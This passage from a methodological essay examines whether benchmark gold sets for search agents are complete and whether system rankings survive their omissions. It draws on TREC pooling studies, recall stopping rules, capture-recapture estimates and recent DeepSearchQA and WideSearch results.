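*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unread documents that are relevant. Low elusion alone doesn't show that few relevant documents were missed, since 2% elusion means 20 missed documents if 1,000 are unread and 2,000 if 100,000 are unread.

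*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) uses a random sample of the unread documents to decide when reviewers can stop screening. Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant documents, 8,000 remain unread, and the target is 95% recall. They have missed the target only if at least 11 of the unread documents are relevant. If 11 are, a random sample of about 1,900 would have only a 5% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers who find nothing relevant in such a sample can therefore stop with 95% confidence that they have reached the target.

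Many reviewers recalculate their estimate of recall as they go and stop when it first reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that this practice is biased. In their example, reviewers aiming for 50% recall stop once they have found five of ten relevant documents sampled at random from a large collection. Their average recall at that point is only about 45%. Lewis and colleagues correct this with a rule that sets in advance how many of the sampled documents reviewers must find. Benchmark builders who keep adding searches until estimated coverage first reaches 95% would make the same mistake.

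The guarantee also requires a lot of reading. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method saved an average of only 17% of the reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that estimating recall with a given confidence can require about 385 relevant documents in the sample. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many.

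### Why the guarantee needs a complete list to sample from

Drawing a random sample requires a sampling frame, which is a list of everything that could be selected. Unlike a fixed corpus, the open web has no such list. Search results can't replace it because search engines select pages by rank and can't return pages they haven't indexed.

*Use of capture-recapture techniques to estimate population size and population totals* covers the case where no complete list of the population exists. Statisticians can estimate the total from two incomplete lists, but they must assume the lists are independent, an assumption that failed for the 60 concerts.

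A fixed corpus makes the guarantee possible, but obtaining it may take too much reading. If 50 of the 553 million documents behind CMASS mention members missing from a gold set, judges would have to read about 11 million random documents to find one. Sampling only documents that contain certain keywords would reduce the reading, but the guarantee would then cover only those documents.

Some questions about the open web have a natural sampling frame. The Taylor Swift question covers 5,600 days, and the gold set lists 533 concerts, which leaves about 5,070 days with none listed. Builders could pick 300 of those days at random and check whether she performed on each. If they found no concerts, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the unlisted days had one. At most about 50 dates would then be missing, and the gold set would cover at least about 91% of her concerts,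 assuming she rarely played twice in a day. The method works only if builders can determine what happened on each sampled day, which is easier for a famous singer than for an obscure one.

### Recovering items held back from the search

Builders can test a gold set for missing items by holding back some known items and checking whether a fresh search finds them. Document reviewers use a version of this called the target method. They draw documents at random until they have ten relevant ones, then start a new search without using those judgments, and stop when it has found all ten. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) generalises a proof that this method guarantees at least 70% recall in 95% of cases.

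If a search finds a share $\ell$ of the qualifying items, its chance of recovering all of $t$ qualifying items held back at random is about $\ell^t$. For $\ell = 0.7$ and $t = 10$, this is under 3%. A search would have to recover all of 29 held-back items to support a claim of 90% coverage with 95% confidence, and all of 59 to support a claim of 95% coverage at the same confidence.

This guarantee requires the held-back items to be a random sample of all qualifying items, including those the builders don't know about. If they come from the builders' own list, the test amounts to capture-recapture. In the concert example, if the first annotator's 40 concerts are held back, the second annotator recovers 32 of them, or 80%. Dividing the second annotator's total of 36 by 0.8 gives the same estimate of 45.

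The held-back items should come from a source that the searches didn't use, such as a promoter's paper records. Suppose builders pick 20 concerts at random from those records and find 15 on their merged list. The estimated coverage is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 91%. The interval is wide, but it correctly excludes 98%. The builders can also add the five missing concerts to their list. The estimate is still only as representative as the promoter's records, which may omit free concerts or those that other companies organised.

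### What a benchmark could publish

For the 44-concert list, the builders could publish the following figures:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Concerts found by each search | 40 and 36, with 32 in common |
| Estimated total if the searches are independent ($\theta = 1$) | 45 |
| Estimated total if $\theta = 5$ | 49 |
| Estimated total if $\theta = 16$ | 60 |
| Concerts from the promoter's records already on the list | 15 of 20 |

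Benchmark builders should also name the sources each annotator used, so that readers can judge which value of $\theta$ is plausible. The raw counts matter more than the estimates because other researchers can use the counts to try different assumptions.

DeepSearchQA, WideSearch, Ko-WideSearch, QAMPARI and CMASS don't appear to publish an estimate of the share of each question's correct answers that the gold set contains. Amouyal and colleagues came closest with their timed search for answers missing from QAMPARI.

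In SeekerGym, Kim and colleagues measure agents' estimates of how much they have found, not estimates of what the gold set lacks. Benchmark builders could calibrate their own search procedure in the same way, by testing it on questions with known totals and using the errors to set a margin for other questions. The margin would probably be too narrow for open-ended questions, because subjects with a known total tend to be better documented.

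Estimates for individual questions will often be too noisy to use, because many gold sets have only a dozen or so items. An average over the whole benchmark would be more precise and would show roughly how far the missing items could lower a perfect agent's score. Averaging doesn't remove the bias from shared sources, so at least some of the held-back items should come from records outside the web.

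## Whether system rankings survive an incomplete gold set

Builders might not need to know how many items are missing if the benchmark still puts the systems in the right order. If omissions lower every system's score by five points, the best system still comes first. In a set of slides, NIST, the US institute that runs TREC, defends pooled collections on the grounds that the goal is to compare systems, so the scores are relative, not absolute. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (Urbano, Marrero and colleagues, 2012), which covers a test of 24 search systems built by students, also treats the order of the systems as what matters.

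Critics reply that omissions lower scores most for agents that search where the builders didn't. In theory, this can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of Agents A and B. Most evidence on how often this happens in practice comes from document search.

### The leave-one-out test

To run the test, researchers take a system that contributed to the pool and treat it as if it had not. They delete from the gold set every relevant document that only this system contributed, rescore the system and see how far its score and rank fall. Repeating this for each contributor gives a rough idea of how far a future system's score and rank could fall because it didn't contribute to the pool.

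In the earlier pooling example, only System 3 contributed document h. Without h, System 3 has three relevant documents in its top five instead of four, so it ties with System 2 instead of leading.

Research groups often submit several similar runs. If researchers remove only one, most of the answers it found stay in the pool because the group's other runs found them too, so the test understates the loss. A stricter version of the test removes every answer that only that group contributed.

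Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded that pooling had probably missed many relevant documents in early TREC collections, so measured recall was too high, but that the relative performance of the systems seemed reliable. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, report that scores in Zobel's leave-one-out test changed by an average of 0.5% on one collection and 2.2% on another. Researchers treated these differences as noise because using different judges or topics can change scores by as much.

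Zobel's two conclusions are compatible because, according to NIST's summary, the missing documents were spread very unevenly across topics but fairly evenly across systems. Each system would therefore have gained about the same from a complete set.

Zobel's result depended on deep pools. Cutting the pools to a depth of 10 substantially reduced the collection's quality, while a depth of 50 did little damage. Most gold sets for search agents are built from far fewer searches than a TREC pool, so the result is weak support for them.

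### A run that lost nearly a quarter of its score

Buckley and colleagues studied a much larger loss, in a collection of 1,033,461 news stories that TREC built in 2005. The organisers pooled the top 55 documents from 50 runs for each of 50 topics. The main score was mean average precision. For one topic, average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} P(r)$$

where $R$ is the number of known relevant documents, the sum covers those the system retrieved, and $P(r)$ is the precision of the results down to document $r$. The mean is taken over all topics.

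Many search systems give extra weight to the words in a topic's title. For one run, Sabir Research instead built each query from the 250 terms that occurred most often in the topic's relevant documents from an older collection, which TREC had used with the same topics.

The run scored only slightly above the median, but it contributed 405 relevant documents that no other run had put in the pool. Without them, its mean average precision would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. The next largest loss was 12%, and no other run lost more than 8%. The average loss was 3.2%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

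Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. A larger collection has more documents that contain the title words, and these fill the top 55 places, leaving no room for relevant documents that use other words. On average, a title word appeared in 72% of the known relevant documents, compared with 59% in the older collection, and the figure was higher for 48 of the 50 topics.

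The leave-one-out test can miss this kind of bias. TREC's 2005 collection of 25 million web pages had an average loss of 3.9%, which seemed acceptable. But most of its runs used only the topic title as their initial query, and a title word appeared in about 90% of the known relevant documents. Removing one such run changes little, because the others found the same kind of document. Buckley and colleagues suspect that this collection is biased too, although no submitted run was different enough to show it.

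A small loss is therefore reassuring only if the pooled systems search in different ways. Agents that share a search tool, like the three in CMASS, could pass the test and still produce a gold set that is unfair to an agent with a different tool.

Buckley and colleagues add that the bias works in one direction, since unjudged documents can only lower a new system's score. If the system still beats the pooled ones, the win is probably real, but a system that loses may also be better than they are.

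### Neural systems on a collection from 1999

Researchers worried that neural search systems, which match meanings as well as words, would score poorly on test collections built before such systems existed. Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8 by adding five new runs, three of them neural, and having assessors judge the new documents these runs retrieved. They then ranked all 134 runs with the original judgments and again after adding the 158 newly found relevant documents.

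The two rankings were almost identical. Kendall's tau was 0.9933 for mean average precision, so about one pair of runs in 300 changed order. No run had found more than 23 of the new documents, or about one for every two topics.

Voorhees and colleagues also tried a much harsher deletion. People had helped to produce some of the original runs, and these runs had contributed 1,131 relevant documents that no other run contributed. When the researchers deleted those documents, the newer runs and the unpooled automatic ones recovered fewer than 100 of them. The collection lost about a fifth of its known relevant documents, but tau was still 0.9818.

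The ranking survived partly because the human-assisted runs scored far higher than the automatic ones. The best human-assisted run scored 0.469 and the best automatic run 0.330, so the human-assisted run could lose credit for many of the documents only it had found and still score higher. The automatic runs had little credit to lose because they hadn't placed the deleted documents in their top 100. A high tau is easier to achieve when systems are this far apart.

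The neural runs also ranked low, at 52nd, 85th and 96th, and their developers hadn't tuned them for this collection. Voorhees and colleagues accept that some other system could still get an unfair score, but they think it unlikely because the system would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on many topics.

That argument is convincing for TREC-8, which had deep pools and strong human searchers, but less so for gold sets that one or two people compiled. A search agent that reads pages and rewrites its queries is also more like the human-assisted runs, which found so much that the others missed, than like those three neural systems.

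### Judging what each new system adds

The September 2026 study *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* applies the leave-one-out test to 11 current search systems, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The systems belong to six families. Five are each based on a different embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, and the sixth uses keywords. For each family, the researchers took the documents that only that family had found, treated them as irrelevant, and counted how many pairs of systems changed order.

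The systems were scored with nDCG@10. This measure gives credit for each relevant document in the first ten results, with more credit for higher ranks, then divides the total by the best possible total for that question.

| Dataset | Pairs that swapped | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
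| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

The effect was smallest where the families had found many of the same documents. On TREC-COVID, a loss of 0.055 could easily change which of two good systems a company buys.

The useful finding is that 19 swaps appeared when nobody judged the new systems' documents. Judging those documents removed all 19, but this follows from the experiment's design, because the full pool defines the correct order and judging the missing documents restores the full pool. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1's judgments were right.

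In another experiment in the same study, the researchers added the 11 systems one at a time, in 500 random orders, and judged every new document each one retrieved. On TREC-COVID and Natural Questions, no pair of systems changed places. On the other two datasets, the only pairs that did had final scores less than 0.001 apart.

Early in each sequence, the pool held the results of only two or three systems and must have lacked many relevant documents. The systems' order hardly changed as those documents were added, because none of the systems already compared had lost credit for them. A ranking becomes less accurate mainly when a system returns a correct document that the grader marks wrong.

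### What carries over to unordered lists

This finding applies only partly to lists. If two search systems both miss a relevant document, adding it to the judgments increases $R$ in the formula for average precision. Both systems' scores for that topic shrink by the same factor, so their order on the topic can't change. F1 scores can shrink by different factors, because the denominator of F1 also includes the length of the agent's list. In the earlier merchant example, the agents swapped places once the undiscovered merchants were counted, even though experts had checked everything either agent returned.

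Each omission also matters more when the gold set is small. TREC-8 has about 95 known relevant documents per topic, while many gold sets have about a dozen items. Suppose 12 items qualify, Agent A returns all 12, and Agent B returns 11. If the gold set omits the same item as B, then A fails exact-set match and B passes, when it should be the reverse. On a benchmark of 71 questions, this one omission changes the gap between the agents by 2.8 percentage points.

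Even on TREC-8, system rankings on individual topics could be unstable. When assessors found four more relevant documents for a topic that had 28, one neural run rose 53 places in that topic's ranking. The change was not apparent in the average over 50 topics. A benchmark with hundreds of list questions also benefits from averaging, but only if the missing answers don't repeatedly lower the same agent's score.

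All the leave-one-out tests above used ranked documents. CMASS has the records needed to run such a test on the evidence for list questions, but Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues don't report rescoring an agent after removing the evidence it found from the gold set.

Their published totals are enough for a rough estimate. On the DeepSearchQA questions, Qwen retrieved an average of 19.8% of the relevant documents, Gemma 17.4% and Sol 15.0%. If those averages hold for all 9,889 relevance judgments together, Qwen found about 1,960 of them. Deleting the 542 documents that only Qwen contributed would lower its recall to between 15% and 17%, depending on how many were duplicates it hadn't retrieved itself. Gemma's recall would rise to about 18%, so Qwen would fall from first place to second or third.

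This estimate concerns the evidence that agents retrieve, not their answers, and the exact-set scores don't depend on that pool. To test the answers, builders would have to record which person or agent found each gold item. They could then delete the items that only one particular person or agent had found and rescore every agent. If the order changed, the ranking depended on that person or agent.

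Repeated use of a benchmark may add another bias. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) hypothesises that researchers who keep improving systems against the same judgments end up fitting the systems to the judges' particular opinions. On a list benchmark, developers could similarly favour agents that leave out the correct answers the builders tend to miss.

### Scores near the ceiling

Rankings are most fragile when the leading systems have similar, nearly perfect scores. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too many Relevants*, describe a 2021 TREC collection with so many relevant documents that the judging budget ran out before assessors had seen an adequate sample. Recall was unreliable even for the systems whose results had formed the judging pool. Measures based on the first few results couldn't separate the systems, because the maximum score was easy to reach on many topics.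 The usual checks of a collection's quality also failed, since they depend on the systems' scores.

As agents improve, faulty gold sets account for a growing share of their recorded failures. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's gold sets are wrong and agents never match the wrong ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time scores 85.5%, and about 31% of its recorded failures are correct answers. An agent that is right 98% of the time scores 93.1%, and about 71% of its recorded failures are correct answers, so a developer who reviews them will mostly find errors in the gold sets.

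In CMASS (October 2026), Sol scored 90.1% on the revised DeepSearchQA questions, matching 64 of 71 gold sets. Each question is worth 1.4 points, so a single faulty gold set could account for a one-question lead between two systems. Qwen and Gemma are that close, with 28 and 27 matches, and they tie at 53.5% when the graders also accept incomplete lists that contain no wrong items.

There is some evidence that Sol's seven failures were real. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave Sol the relevant documents, it answered six of the seven correctly, and people confirmed that the remaining error was Sol's. But the builders had chosen those documents to support the gold answers, so, as with BrowseComp-Plus, the test can't show that the answers are complete.

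Recent results on the original DeepSearchQA questions are also close. *DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter* (OpenRouter, 2026) compares combinations of models and search services, using runs from August 2026. Claude Opus 5 gave complete answers to 77.0% of the questions with the Parallel search service and 76.5% with Perplexity's search. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 75.0% with OpenAI's search. The models saw only excerpts from search results, so these scores are lower than those of agents that can open pages.

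The 95% range for the leading score is 73.9% to 79.9%, which includes the other two scores. The three combinations also answered different numbers of questions (745, 447 and 100). Running all three on the full 900 questions would reduce the role of chance, but it wouldn't correct the gold sets.

If a share $e$ of the gold sets is faulty, the measured gap between two agents can be wrong by as much as $2e$, because on each faulty question the better agent can lose a pass it deserved while the other gains one it didn't. A lead of half a percentage point is therefore certain to survive gold errors only if fewer than 0.25% of the gold sets are faulty, which is about two in 900. Real errors will rarely all favour one agent, but builders can't assume they will cancel out.

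F1 gives partial credit, so each error lowers the score less, but small gaps between systems are still hard to interpret. AllThings.How, a technology site, reports F1 scores on DeepSearchQA of 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for its successor, Opus 4.7. Omissions from the gold sets could produce a drop of this size. If a fifth of the gold sets listed only 80% of the correct answers, a newer model that found every correct answer would score 2.2 points below an older one that returned exactly the listed items. In this case a real decline is more likely, because Opus 4.7 also scored 4.4 points lower on BrowseComp, whose questions have single short answers. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had reached 95.0 on DeepSearchQA, where a two-point difference is 40% of the five points remaining.

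To settle a close ranking, builders can start by checking the questions on which the leading agents gave different answers. If two agents return the same list, correcting the gold set affects both equally. The check needs to include questions that both agents failed, because the grader may have failed both when one of them was right.

WideSearch is much further from its ceiling on complete tables. In OpenRouter's WideSearch results, also from August 2026, these were the best scores for four models with Perplexity's search:

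| Model | F1 by cell | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 20.2% |

In 2025, the best system completed about 5% of the tables, so agents have improved a lot. The order of the two leaders depends on the measure, and one of them completed one more table out of 100 than the other.

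Oddly, the models differ by almost 16 points on F1 but by only two on complete tables. Perhaps about a fifth of the tables are easy enough for all four models, or perhaps many of the other tables contain an error, so that even a perfect agent would fail them. The published averages fit both explanations. Wong and colleagues could investigate by listing the tables that no agent or person has completed. If several strong agents add the same unlisted row to one of those tables, that row is a good place to start checking.
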